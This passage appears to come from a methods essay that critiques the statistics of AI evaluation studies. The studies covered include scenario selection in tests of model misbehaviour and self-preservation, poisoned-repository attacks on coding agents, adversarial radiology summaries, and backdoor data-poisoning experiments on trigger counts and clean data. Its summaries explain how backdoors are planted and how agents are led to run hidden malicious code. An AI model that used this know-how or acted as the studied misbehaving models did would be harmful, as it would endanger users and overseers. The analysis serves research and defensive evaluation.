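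Running the selected version again would expose this error, but new data would not remove a subtler form of it. Language models are sensitive to exact wording, so the 20 versions probably have different true rates. The selected version may have a high rate because of its particular combination of details, and removing the threat changes that combination. Changing the company's name might also lower the rate. The drop would then be real, but it would not be good evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself.

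Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on randomly drawn combinations of factor levels, aiming to raise the average rate of misbehaviour and not just the rate in the most provocative combination. They also chose the models for these tests at random, to avoid fitting the scenarios to one model.

The protection is incomplete because some levels were more common than others. For example, 75% of combinations had a goal conflict and only 25% had human review, so the researchers got more feedback on how their rewrites worked with a goal conflict and without human review. They acknowledge that this could bias the estimates towards less misbehaviour at the rarer levels, though they do not consider it a major problem. The precautions also do not make the scenarios typical of ordinary use, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test.

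Choosing after the experiment which conditions to compare causes a similar bias. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency, and gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under each of the 27 combinations. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared the best single-constraint condition (82.9% of problems solved) with the worst three-constraint condition (73.2%) and obtained a p-value of 0.004.

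That p-value would be valid if they had chosen the pair in advance. The published figures imply that the two conditions gave different results on 28 problems. Even if all conditions had the same true success rate and any two disagreed this often, the best of the six single-constraint conditions would beat the worst of the eight triple-constraint ones by about six points on average. Much of the gap of almost ten points could therefore come from choosing to compare the best condition with the worst.

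The main claim of Jadhav and colleagues is that constraints can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. They predict the success rate under three constraints by adding the three separate changes to the unconstrained rate $Y_0$:

$$Y_0 + (Y_f - Y_0) + (Y_p - Y_0) + (Y_u - Y_0) = Y_f + Y_p + Y_u - 2Y_0$$

where $Y_f$, $Y_p$ and $Y_u$ are the rates with only the format, the persona or the urgency constraint. All eight triple combinations for GPT-4o-mini fell short of this prediction, by 3 to 12 points. However, the same $Y_0$ enters every prediction with a weight of −2. If it were two points too low by chance, all eight predictions would be four points too high, so the eight shortfalls are not independent confirmations. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no shortfall on average.

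### A task factor that includes the file

Coding agents are programs that use a language model to read files, edit code and run commands. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's choices affect an agent working in a poisoned repository, a software project in which an attacker has hidden malicious code. They varied the task (four levels), the prompt style (four) and the additional instructions given to the agent (three). They ran each of the 48 combinations on 20 repositories with each of two ways of hiding the code, for 1,920 runs. The main experiment used OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4.

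| Task | Poisoned file | ASR (95% interval) | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% |

The paper describes this as up to a 4.5-fold difference, though 45.5 divided by 8.6 is 5.3. Either way, the choice of task has a large effect. Zhu and colleagues explain the contrast between the first two rows by saying that the agent audits configuration files when setting up a project but treats test files as code to execute when running tests.

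The experiment cannot establish this, because task is a bundled factor. Changing the task from setting up the project to running the tests also changes which file is poisoned. Agents may be more suspicious of configuration files whatever the task, or malicious code may stand out more in those files. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the file, researchers would have to poison each kind of file under each task.

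Zhu and colleagues support their explanation by looking only at runs in which the agent read the poisoned file. Without additional instructions, the attack succeeded in 51% of such runs when the task was to run the tests and in 26% when it was to set up the project. But reading the file is a post-treatment variable, since the task influences which files the agent opens. The published percentages also imply the results for the remaining runs:

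| Task | Attack succeeded, file read | Attack succeeded, file not read |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Set up the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |

The order of the tasks reverses in runs where the agent did not read the file, although there are few such runs. An agent can evidently run malicious code without reading it first, so comparing only the runs where it read the file does not hold exposure constant.

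The three tasks with a poisoned test file are more comparable, but their rates still range from 8.6% to 45.5%. This is probably because an agent told to run all the tests will run the poisoned one, while an agent fixing a bug may never reach it. The rates are useful to anyone using such an agent, but they depend more on how often the agent runs the file than on how well it recognises an attack.

### Two similar odds ratios, one of them significant

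Zhu and colleagues sorted real prompts from social media into 15 styles, ran a preliminary experiment on part of the benchmark, and kept the three styles that differed most from the baseline. The effects of these three probably overstate how much prompt style usually matters. If both experiments used the same repositories, the peculiarities of those repositories could also have influenced the selection and the final result in the same direction.

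The regression adjusts for task and additional instructions, and gives these odds ratios relative to the baseline prompt, which had an ASR of 25.8%:

| Style | ASR | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 0.74 (0.54–1.01) | 0.061 |
| Terse and underspecified | 20.5% | 0.71 (0.51–0.98) | 0.036 |
| Vague, with typing errors | 26.5% | 1.04 (0.76–1.41) | 0.811 |

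The terse and chatty styles reduced attack success by almost the same amount, although the paper singles out the terse style's effect as significant. Their attack success rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The odds ratio between them is about 0.96, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.3, so there is no evidence that one style reduces attack success more than the other. Claiming that two effects differ requires testing the difference itself, because one p-value can fall below 0.05 and the other above it even when the effects are nearly equal.

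Even the significant result is weak. A simple correction for comparing three styles with the baseline triples its p-value to about 0.11, and the analysis does not account for similarities between runs on the same repository.

The same mistake affects the conclusion about security rules. The paper reports that additional instructions mainly change how often the agent warns the user, not how often attacks succeed. Comparing ordinary instructions with and without security rules shows the effect of the rules most clearly. With the rules, warnings rose by 4.7 points, from 10.1% to 14.8%, with an interval of about 1 to 8. The ASR fell by 3.2 points, from 25.5% to 22.3%, with an interval from a decrease of about 8 to an increase of about 1.5. The increase in warnings is better established, but the data are compatible with an equally large reduction in successful attacks.

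The average effect of a style may also hide differences between tasks. These are the ASRs for each task, averaged over the three sets of additional instructions, with about 120 runs per entry:

| Task | Baseline | Chatty | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 28.7% | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.2% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| Fix a bug | 9.3% | 3.4% | 10.9% |

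Terse prompts were associated with fewer successful attacks in the first two tasks but not in the other two. A rough test of whether the odds ratio for the terse style varies between tasks gives a p-value of about 0.09, so this pattern is only suggestive. The published regression assumes the odds ratio is the same for every task.

Zhu and colleagues also give two opposing explanations for the effect of the terse style. In the abstract, they say that vague prompts lead the agent to do less, so it is less likely to reach the malicious code, but in the results section they say that such prompts lead it to explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files. The data fit the first explanation better, because with terse prompts the agent completed fewer tasks (54.7% against 62.3%) and did not give more warnings (10.6% against 12.7%).

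In a case study, the agent made 37 tool calls after a terse prompt and 52 after the baseline prompt. But that terse prompt reads like a feature request, and terse prompts did not reduce attack success for feature requests on average. To test the explanation, an experiment would also have to set how much work the agent may do, for instance by capping its tool calls.

### Which claims need a causal disclaimer

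The basic effects of the prompts can be interpreted causally, although the researchers caution in an appendix to the paper that the regression "should not be interpreted as a causal intervention analysis". They ran every style with every task on every repository, so a style cannot be correlated with easier tasks or safer repositories. The difference between the terse and baseline rates therefore estimates the average causal effect of replacing these baseline prompts with these terse ones, for this agent and these repositories. The task differences are also causal if "task" includes the choice of poisoned file.

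The caution does apply to the explanations for these effects, because the researchers did not assign how the agent interprets a file or how thoroughly it explores a project. They also did not isolate terseness, since the terse prompts were indirect and left out details. Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a lower ASR than Codex with GPT-5.4, but both the software and the language model differed, so the result cannot be attributed to either one.

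The appendix also notes that the analysis does not measure how results vary across repeated runs of the same configuration on one repository. This limits the study's conclusions about individual repositories, but it does not make the average effects any less causal.

### When an average odds ratio hides opposite effects

A factor can have almost no average effect because it does nothing or because it helps some models and harms others. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, had enough data to distinguish these two cases. They altered 300 radiology reports by replacing terms (such as "mild" with "severe") or removing findings. Six language models then summarised the reports for patients, following a one-sentence prompt or a detailed one. With five levels of alteration, this gave 18,000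 evaluations.

GPT-5 judged each summary on four metrics: whether it preserved the unaltered facts (factual faithfulness), whether it preserved the degree of diagnostic certainty (certainty fidelity), whether it added content that was not in the source (hallucination), and whether it reflected the alteration (sensitivity). GPT-5 agreed only moderately with two radiologists, about as well as they agreed with each other.

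For each metric, the researchers fitted a regression with all pairwise interactions between model, prompt, type and level of alteration, and dataset. The interactions were jointly significant for all four metrics, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁹, so a table of main effects alone would misrepresent the data. The joint test does not show which interactions matter, and some of them, such as the one between model and dataset, do not involve the prompt. A separate test of the interaction between prompt and model was also significant for every metric, with p-values of 0.000014 or less.

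These are the odds ratios for the detailed prompt relative to the short one:

| Model | Faithful summary | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 (0.69–1.13) | 0.85 (0.71–1.03) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.33 (1.11–1.60) | 0.90 (0.76–1.06) |
| MedGemma | 0.76 (0.63–0.91) | 0.98 (0.83–1.14) |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.20 (1.01–1.41) | 0.90 (0.77–1.05) |
| Qwen 3 | 0.81 (0.70–0.94) | 1.52 (1.31–1.77) |
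| Llama 3.1 | 1.07 (0.93–1.24) | 0.80 (0.68–0.93) |
| Average | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) | 0.97 (0.90–1.04) |

The average is calculated on the logarithmic scale:

$$\log \mathrm{OR}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{6} \log \mathrm{OR}_m$$

On this scale, odds ratios of 2 and 0.5 cancel out exactly. The odds ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MedGemma, 1.33 and 0.76, multiply to about 1.01, so the average for these two models alone would be almost exactly 1. The average for faithfulness therefore does hide opposite effects, with some intervals entirely above 1 and others entirely below it.

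The effects are modest. When the alteration replaced terms, the detailed prompt raised the share of faithful summaries from 70.3% to 75.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lowered it from 71.3% to 67.0% for MedGemma. The choice of model mattered far more. About 85% of GPT-5-mini's summaries were faithful, compared with less than 50% for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1.

For hallucinations, the average is near 1 for a different reason. Five of the six odds ratios are below 1, but a large increase for Qwen 3 offsets them. Of those five, only the one for Llama 3.1 is clearly below 1. Without Qwen 3, the average would be about 0.88. Dropping a model because of its result would be another case of selecting conditions after the fact, but a hospital that does not use Qwen 3 has good reason to look at the other rows.

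The weights of an average can also depend on incidental features of the design. For sensitivity, the detailed prompt had an odds ratio of 0.84 when the alteration replaced terms and 1.17 when it removed findings. The reported average of 0.96 gives the odds ratio for replacement a weight of three fifths, because the experiment had three levels of replacement and two of removal. Equal weights would give an average of 0.99.

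An effect can appear to reverse without there being an interaction. For faithfulness, the odds ratio was 1.06 (0.97–1.16) when terms were replaced and 0.88 (0.79–0.99) when findings were removed. Only the second interval excludes 1, but the test for an interaction between prompt and alteration gave a p-value of 0.079. Paschali and colleagues therefore mark the two odds ratios as not to be interpreted.

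An average can combine opposite effects on different levels of the outcome. The sensitivity score is 0 if the summary misses the alterations, 1 if it reflects them partly and 2 if it reflects them fully. Compared with replacing one term, replacing up to 16 multiplied the odds of scoring at least 1 by 13.6 but lowered the odds of scoring 2 to 0.55 times their previous value. With so many changes, a summary is likely to include at least one but unlikely to include them all. A regression that assumes a single odds ratio for the whole scale gives 1.76, which describes neither effect, and the researchers advise against interpreting it.

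Even the separate odds ratios do not show which part of the detailed prompt caused the effect. The prompt included the role of a medical communication specialist, a request for plain language, a warning that the summary would be evaluated and advice against alarming the patient. That advice could make a model less likely to pass on a change from "mild" to "severe", but testing this would require prompts that differ only in whether they include it.

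### Other wordings, models and users

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a type of prompt, but they can test only specific wordings of it. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested how four kinds of manipulative language affect six models' answers to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. They represented each kind with one fixed passage. The "directive control" passage told the model to follow instructions exactly, not to argue and to answer "the way I want".

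That many questions can make the estimated effect of this passage very precise. But for a claim about commanding language in general, the experimental unit is the wording, and the experiment tested only one. Another passage could have a different effect, especially if it left out the request for a particular kind of answer. Researchers could write several passages for each kind of language and measure how much the effect varies between them.

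The passage also had opposite effects in different models. An and colleagues coded the factors as −1 and +1, so the odds ratio for adding the passage is the exponential of twice the coefficient. Adding the passage multiplied the estimated odds of a correct answer by about 1.4 for Qwen3-Max and by about 0.44 for Qwen3-8B. It would not be safe to assume that either figure holds for another model, even one from the same company.

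The effect of a task can also depend on the software around the model. In the experiment on poisoned repositories, Codex with GPT-5.4 and no additional instructions had an ASR of 44.7% when running the tests and 29.6% when setting up the project. OpenCode, another agent, had rates of 13.1% and 12.2% with the same model. The gap between the two tasks was therefore 15.1 percentage points with Codex but only 0.9 with OpenCode, although the order was the same and Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of the task as consistent across agents.

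Experiments with assigned prompts also cannot measure how attack rates differ between real groups of users. People who write terse prompts may be more experienced, work on different projects or check the agent's actions more closely. The coefficient for terse prompts estimates how the attack rate changes when a researcher rewrites the same request tersely. A comparison of terse and talkative users would include the effects of all their other differences, and prompt style would again be an observed factor.

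## Experiments that train models under assigned conditions

Researchers who train models themselves can set a factor before training starts, which rules out confounding by a developer's other choices. But the conditions of a training run are still arithmetically linked. If researchers add clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones, the dataset grows, the poison rate falls, and training takes more steps for the same number of passes through the data. An estimate of "the effect of clean data" is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers state what they held fixed.

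### Poison count and poison rate in 72 models

Larger datasets make poisoning harder if an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data, but not if a certain number of documents is enough. To find out which is true, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The poison planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. The outcome was how much the trigger increased perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 counted as a successful attack.

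| Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion |
| 7 billion | 140 billion |
| 13 billion | 260 billion |

The researchers trained models for each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 and 500 at every model size. In the main design, which used 20 training tokens per parameter, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poison rate differed by a factor of 22 between these models, with no visible difference in the attack's success.

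The main design cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, because both grow in the same proportion. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on the base-10 logarithms of model size and training tokens, with coefficients $\beta_N$ and $\beta_D$. A model ten times larger is trained on ten times the data, so the outcome changes by $\beta_N + \beta_D$. A flat result shows only that this sum is close to zero. Larger models might learn the poison more readily, as Bowen and colleagues found in most model series, while the additional clean data dilutes it enough to cancel this effect. Souly and colleagues mention this possibility.

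The runs with half and double the usual data partly separate model size from the amount of data. Across the eight combinations, the logarithms of size and data still have a correlation of 0.91. In a regression on both logarithms, $\beta_D$ depends entirely on the half-data and double-data runs, because only they depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The direct evidence that the amount of clean data makes no difference at a fixed model size therefore comes only from models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, over a fourfold range of data, and the claim is an extrapolation for larger models.

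### How strong the evidence for "no effect" is

The shaded bands in the paper's graphs run from the lowest to the highest result from three seeds, so they are not confidence intervals. If the seeds are independent, each band has a 75% chance of containing the median of all possible runs. Overlapping bands also do not show how large a difference between two model sizes could be.

Whether an attack succeeded gives even less information, since every attack failed at one tested count and succeeded at the next. The number of documents needed could be 110 for one model and 240 for another, and the results would look the same. Still, this number can differ by a factor of at most 2.5 over the 43-fold range from 6 to 260 billion tokens. If it grows as a power of the amount of data, the exponent can't be much above 0.24, whereas an attack that needed a fixed poison rate would have an exponent of 1.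 Ten times the data, with model size growing alongside, would then require at most about 1.7 times as many poisoned documents. The study therefore gives strong evidence against a fixed rate but weaker evidence for an exactly constant count.

The researchers spread the poison evenly through the data, so a run with 500 poisoned documents had seen 250 of them halfway through. The training curves show that backdoors appeared at similar stages of training in models of all sizes, and the timing was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

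The poison counts in an experiment determine whether it can detect the effects of other factors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attack success was about 50% with 19 poisoned examples and over 90% with 23. Another factor that halves the odds of success would lower a success rate of 50% to 33%, but a rate of 90% only to 82%. At 50 poisoned examples, where the backdoor was fully established, its effect would be invisible. An experiment that used only 5 and 50 poisoned examples would detect almost no effects other than that of the count.

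Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of data over a wider range while keeping the model the same. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and attack success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, they searched for an equation that predicts the ASR from the poison count $c$ and the total number of examples $n$, and obtained

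$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{c}}$$

According to this equation, an ASR of 50% requires about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000, so the number needed depends only weakly on dataset size. If a fixed proportion were needed, the second number would be about 1,700. The researchers caution that many equations fit about equally well within the range tested, and that small changes to the data can lead to a different one.

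A count that is nearly constant in one setup can also differ in another. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) found a much higher threshold for a backdoor in a model that operates software tools. Its 161 training runs combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and a run counted as a success if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Grouped by poison rate, the same runs showed no steady trend.

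### The same fit with count or rate

Suppose four training runs give these invented results.

| Poisoned examples | Total examples | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 50% |

One analyst uses the poison count $c$ and the total $n$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha + b \log c + g \log n$$

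With base-10 logarithms, $b$ is 20 points and $g$ is zero, so the analyst reports that dataset size has no effect. Another analyst prefers the poison rate $r = c/n$. Since $\log c = \log r + \log n$, the equation becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha + b \log r + (b + g) \log n$$

The coefficient of dataset size is now 20 points, and this analyst reports that larger datasets make models more vulnerable. Both equations predict the same result for every run, so no test of fit can distinguish between them.

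With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, the coefficient of $\log n$ measures the effect of adding only clean examples. With the poisoning rate held fixed, it measures the effect of adding clean and poisoned examples in their existing proportion. The first coefficient is relevant if an attacker can plant a fixed number of web pages, and the second if a developer's larger web crawl would pick up poisoned pages at the same rate as before.

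Leaving out dataset size and regressing the ASR on the rate alone gives a third answer, 10 points for a tenfold increase in the rate. This is half the coefficient in the full equation, because the runs with the larger dataset have lower rates but the same ASR. A regression that includes count, rate and total together has no unique solution, since any two of their logarithms determine the third. If all runs have the same total, as in the fine-tuning study by Bowen and colleagues, count and rate are the same factor in different units.

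### When clean data strengthens the poison

Additional clean data has so far had little or no effect, but in experiments described in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), it created the backdoor. The researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These lists contain no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated output if another copy of the same model produced it. The clean examples were lists the model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions.

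| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Poison rate | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The first two rows keep the poison count fixed, and the other three keep the total fixed. Users with other names got no German answers in either case.

A straight line cannot fit the last three rows. Researchers who tested only poison rates of 0% and 30% would find that each increase of ten percentage points in the rate raises German answers by about 20 points. Those who tested only 30% and 100% would find a decrease of about 8 points, and those who tested only 0% and 100% would find no effect. Adding the square of the rate to the regression would allow a peak, but a parabola that is zero at both ends peaks at 50%, not 30%. Treating each rate as a separate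 level avoids imposing a shape but requires more coefficients.

Even a flexible curve would fail if it were fitted to the poisoning rate alone. In the same experiment with another model, Gemma 3, poisoning 750 of 30,000 lists (2.5%) produced no German answers, while poisoning 2,500 of 100,000 (also 2.5%) produced 92% German answers. The 92% result comes from a single run.

Adding clean data can also weaken the effect of poisoning. With 500 poisoned lists, between 10% and 24% of Qwen3-8B's answers were German when training included 25,000 clean lists, but at most 2% were German with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the figure stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. The coefficient for clean data would therefore be positive, negative or near zero depending on the poison count and the range of clean data. A regression with only main effects would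 miss this interaction.

Adding 100,000 clean lists also made training about 21 times longer, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same. To check whether this mattered, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for equally many steps and still got no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4%. Therefore, neither longer training nor a larger dataset can explain the rise to 72%. The researchers did not repeat the check for smaller amounts of clean data, so training length may have influenced the shape of the curve between zero and 100,000 clean lists.

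The height of the peak is less certain than its existence. At a poison rate of 30%, the first set of runs gave 58.7%, but a second set, with newly generated data and one changed training setting, gave 36.7%. The highest average in the second set was 46.0%, at a rate of 35%. Some decline was likely because the original peak was the highest of several averages, each from three runs.

"Clean data" is a factor with several versions, which can have opposite effects. In an experiment with a small image classifier, the poisoned data was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers measured how often the classifier mistook other digits with the patch for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of other digits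 lowered it to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the difference came from the kind of clean data.

### A ridge-regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Here the regression is a simplified substitute for the language model, not an analysis of the experimental results. It uses two features, the list-continuation task and the trigger name Michael, to predict how strongly a training answer carries the trait, which is the influence of the German instruction.

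In the poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together. The data therefore determine only the sum of their contributions, $b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}}$, and the penalty decides how to divide it:

$$a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

In this formula, $a$ and $c$ are the strengths of the penalties on the contributions of the task and the trigger name, respectively. The researchers assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than a single name, so the task needs a smaller coefficient to produce a given contribution, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The total penalty is lowest when the trigger name's share is only $a/(a+c)$, or about 3% with the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. The model therefore links the trait almost entirely to continuing lists. An ordinary question from Michael includes the name but not the task, so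 the model answers in English.

Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so they contradict this link. In the equation, $n_c$ clean examples have the same effect as raising the penalty on the task from $a$ to $a + q\,n_c$, where $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). It now costs less to attribute the trait to the name. With $n_p$ poisoned examples, the share of the trait that appears in answers to ordinary questions from Michael is

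$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples and $q = 1$, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. When the total is fixed, each added poisoned example replaces a clean one. This shrinks the term $c/n_p$ but enlarges the last term, so $L$ is highest at an intermediate poison rate of about $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$. That rate can't exceed 50%, and a peak at 30% would correspond to a $q$ of about 0.18.

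The formula also implies that unrelated clean data should not help the model learn the backdoor. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, German answers fell to 0%. But the formula also predicts almost no backdoor without clean data, however much poison there is, whereas Gemma 3 learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. It also predicts that more clean data never weakens the backdoor, but this happened with 500 poisoned lists. The researchers suggest that training in batches caused this decline, since it began when a batch contained less than one poisoned list on average. They describe their account as a simplified hypothesis.

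Despite these failures, the formula may explain how clean data can be essential in one study and irrelevant in another. Once there is plenty of clean data of the same kind, the last term nearly vanishes and $L$ depends almost entirely on the poison count. In the example with 5,000 poisoned examples, going from 100,000 to a million clean ones raises $L$ only from 0.76 to 0.77. The pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues are well within this range, because clean text made up more than 99.9% of the data in every run. Their Llama fine-tuning data also included contrasting examples. Each harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer was matched by one without the trigger and with a refusal. The clean data that varied independently of the poison consisted of harmless instructions. Neither experiment tested training without the contrasting examples. Clarke and colleagues used small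 models and mostly fine-tuning, so this explanation is still untested for pretraining.

### A learning rate with opposite effects

The effect of an assigned factor can also depend on the attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained image classifiers at 15 learning rates and tested each against two attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses their own models to create adversarial examples that may also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and adjusts them based on its responses. The study allowed at most 500 queries per image. The table shows some of the results for one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, averaged over three training runs.

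| Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from the default to 0.0001 raises robust accuracy against the transfer attack by 48 points and lowers it against the query attack by 13. A regression that pooled the attacks with equal weights would give an average gain of 17.5 points, which is far from the effect on either attack. A single slope would also fit the transfer results poorly, because almost all of the change occurs below a learning rate of 0.01.

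The abstract reports gains of up to 64% from lowering the learning rate and up to 28% from raising it. These are percentage-point differences between the best and worst learning rates in the most favourable setup, a group of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data. Raising the learning rate above the default did not help the single classifier, so the advice to raise it applies mainly to people starting from a very low rate. On the larger ImageNet dataset, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 improved robust accuracy against the transfer attack by only 9 points and reduced ordinary accuracy by 22.

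Zimmer and Karame also held the attacker's learning rate fixed, creating the transfer attacks on ten models trained with default settings. Lowering the target's learning rate therefore also made the target less similar to the attacker's models. In their explanation, a lower rate makes the target's responses to small input changes less smooth, and it makes the directions in which the target is most sensitive less similar to those of the attacker's models. But an attacker who knew about the defence could train models at the low rate too. Researchers could measure how much protection would remain by varying both learning rates in all combinations.

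The study varied one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults. The coefficient for learning rate is therefore a simple effect at the default batch size, weight decay and momentum, and the design cannot estimate interactions between these settings. A separate search over 100 combinations provides some evidence that combinations matter. It found a single classifier with robust accuracies of 51% against the transfer attack and 30% against the query attack. When only the learning rate varied, no value gave more than 21% against the query attack while keeping at least 39% against the transfer attack. The search selected this classifier for its good results, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

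### Slopes that change during training

Even with the same data and outcome, the estimated slope can depend on when the researchers take the measurement. One example is the relationship $C\varepsilon^a$ that Halder and colleagues found between the poison rate $\varepsilon$ and the damage to a model's predictions of clean text, in which both $C$ and $a$ drifted during training. Taking logarithms turns it into a linear regression:

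$$\log(\text{damage}) = \log C + a \log \varepsilon$$

The slope $a$ is 1 if doubling the poison rate doubles the damage, and 2 if it quadruples it.

The paper's theory gives reasons why the slope is not constant. If the trained model responded smoothly to a little poison and clean training had fully reached its optimum, the slope would generally be 2, because error near a smooth minimum grows with the square of the distance from it. Other slopes are possible when rare examples carry much of the information and the learning method limits their influence. A higher limit preserves more of that information but also gives the poison more influence, so the best limit depends on the poison rate.

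Halder and colleagues solve a simplified version of this problem exactly. For one choice of how rare the informative examples are, they find a slope of 1 when there is abundant data for every parameter and 0.5 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. The poison shifts every parameter slightly in the first case and shifts a few parameters a lot in the second. Reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100 would cut the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. A slope fitted at moderate poison rates may therefore be wrong at much lower ones.

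For real language models, the argument relies on additional assumptions that the researchers leave for future work. It predicts that the slope starts near 1, then falls in smaller models and rises in larger ones. A regression that pooled measurements from different stages of training would average over these changes. Including an interaction between $\log \varepsilon$ and training stage would let the slope vary.

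The drift also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The higher values of $C$ and $a$ for larger models were measured at the end of training, and the length of training depends on model size. By the paper's formula, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, should have trained on about 20 billion tokens, but the paper's table lists 39.9 billion. If the comparison uses the end of that longer run, part of the apparent effect of size could come from the additional training.

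Later training on clean data can also flatten a slope. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on preferences between companies, a tenfold increase in the poison rate raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by an average of 7.8 percentage points before instruction tuning and 2.8 points after.

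## Matched experiments that test a suspected cause

A difference in robustness between two groups of models usually has several possible explanations. To test one of them, researchers can list the other ways the groups differ and then train pairs of models that differ in only one of those ways. It is hard to ensure that the two models in a pair differ in nothing else.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

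Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. The CLIP models that OpenAI introduced in 2021 lost only about 6 and also did unusually well on other shifted test sets. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so these results did not show which change made the models more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, using effective robustness as the outcome.

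| Suspected cause | Comparison | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Random subsets of the same data, from earlier studies | No change |
| Language during training | Captions or class labels for the same images | About the same |
| Language in the test prompts | Over 100 combinations of wordings and class names | Higher only where accuracy fell |
| Contrastive training objective | Several contrastive methods, all trained on ImageNet | Little or no gain |
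| Training distribution | Varied photographs from Flickr instead of ImageNet | Clear gain |

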